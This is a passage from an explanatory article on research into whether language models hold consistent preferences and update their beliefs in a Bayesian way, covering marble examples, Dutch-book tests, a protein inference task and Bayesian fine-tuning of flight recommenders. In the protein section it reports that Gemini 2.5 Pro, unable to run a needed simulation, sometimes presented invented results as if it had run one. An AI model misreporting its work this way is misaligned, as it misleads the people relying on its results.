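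The fitted utilities therefore predict answers to one kind of question very well but don't predict effort. They may predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and others in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and their refusals, but had mixed effects on how well the models did tasks. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using tests of consistent choice to diagnose a trained system, not to show that it has a stable utility function.

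### How training can produce Bayesian beliefs

A rational believer also has to change its mind by the right amount. Suppose half of all bags contain 70% red marbles and half contain 30%, and the rest of the marbles are blue. Someone draws a marble from an unknown bag, looks at it and puts it back. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

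After one red marble, the probability that the bag is mostly red is 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 70%. A second red marble raises it to 84.5%, and a blue one then brings it back to 70%. The order of the draws doesn't affect the final probability.

A network can learn to do this without anyone programming the rule. Suppose engineers train it on millions of such bags to predict the next marble. Among bags whose first marble is red, 70% are mostly red, so the next marble is red with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. A standard training penalty is lowest on average when the network predicts 58%, which is what a Bayesian would predict.

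In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether real networks learn to act like ideal Bayesian agents. They trained networks with memory on many prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which a player has to find out which gambling machine pays best. The networks behaved much like the ideal agents, and their internal workings were similar in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

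The result applies to tasks like those in training. A network trained only on the two kinds of bag will treat a bag with 95% red marbles as one with 70%, however many marbles it sees. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a related limit of ideal Bayesian agents, which act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain they were and don't become more cautious when they lack knowledge.

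Language models also learn by predicting, so we might expect them to update in a Bayesian way on examples in a prompt. One test uses the fact that a Bayesian doesn't expect its belief to rise or fall on average. After one red marble, the belief is 70%. The next marble has a 58% chance of being red, which would raise the belief to 84.5%, and a 42% chance of being blue, which would lower it to 50%. The average, 0.58 × 84.5% + 0.42 × 50%, is still 70%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

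*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this idea to language models. According to Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the study found that the models violated a related requirement, that the order of equally informative examples shouldn't matter. Filbry and colleagues also cite several studies in which transformers, the type of network used in most language models, approximated Bayesian updating when researchers trained them specifically to do so.

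### Belief updating in deployed models

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent before any new evidence arrived. If a model gives one team in a final a 60% chance of winning and the other 50%, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns $1 whoever wins, a guaranteed loss called a Dutch book.

Three models answered 30 sets of forecasting questions, and usually gave contradictory probabilities when each question came in a separate chat. For nearly every combination of model and probability rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half the sets. When the questions came in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B's in only one. The models could keep their answers consistent when they could see them all, but nothing carried a belief from one chat to another. In logical induction,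 traders would profit from such contradictions until the prices changed.

The researchers then tested belief updating in an invented world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt supplied every probability that Bayes' rule requires. Without reasoning, all five models ended up with a probability for the true class more than 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the exact Bayesian.

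A harder version had no simple formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported invented results as if it had. Once it could write and run Python code, it matched the Bayesian again.

These results show that recent models can calculate with Bayes' rule. Everyday evidence is harder to use because it doesn't come with stated probabilities. Filbry and colleagues tested something closer to this with a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared each model's conclusions with its own estimates of how likely each reply was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B drew conclusions that mostly matched its estimates for up to ten questions, though less exactly than in the protein task.

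Other experiments found a gap between inferring what is going on and acting on it. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities from a conversation, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in repeated games, but by too little later. Telling models to use Bayesian updating may not be enough, since models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) deviated from it even when instructed to use it.

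### Training a model to update

Developers can also train models directly to update their beliefs better. Linlu Qiu and others built a task in which a model recommends one of three flights to a customer in each of five rounds. The customer has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each round, the model learns which flight the customer wanted.

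*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines two copies of Gemma 2 9B, one trained on a customer's true choices and the other on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant. The assistant is sometimes wrong, especially early on, when it knows little about the customer. The copy trained on its recommendations agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on true choices and about a third for the original model.

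This score favours the copy trained to imitate the assistant, but there is a plausible reason why even the assistant's errors are useful training data. The assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, whereas a customer's true choice in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could yet know. A model trained on the true choices therefore learns partly from chance. When the Bayesian-trained copy disagreed with the assistant, it also tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third.

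Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for beliefs inside the models. They took the models' internal signals from conversations with customers who had a strong preference, such as for low prices, and inserted those signals into other conversations. If a model used the inserted belief, it should have changed its recommendation exactly when the assistant would. The Bayesian-trained copy responded correctly 77% of the time and the other copy 52%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

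Tsvilodub and colleagues also read each copy's beliefs from its internal signals and used the exact formula to turn them into recommendations. This raised the Bayesian-trained copy's agreement with the assistant by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, but raised the other's by 9 points, to 78%. The first copy was therefore already using most of what it had learned about the customer, whereas the second had information that it didn't use. They conclude that even the better copy is not "a genuine Bayesian decision maker", because its beliefs are imperfect and it only partly uses them. Llama and Qwen models of similar size showed the same pattern, but the experiments covered only flight recommendations.

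*BASIL* (2025) describes another approach, which doesn't need an ideal assistant. Models are trained to prefer whichever of their own answers best follow Bayes' rule, given the probabilities they stated beforehand. This can reward a model for updating consistently from a false starting belief. For example, a model that begins almost certain that HIV does not cause AIDS could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still need a lot of evidence to correct that belief.
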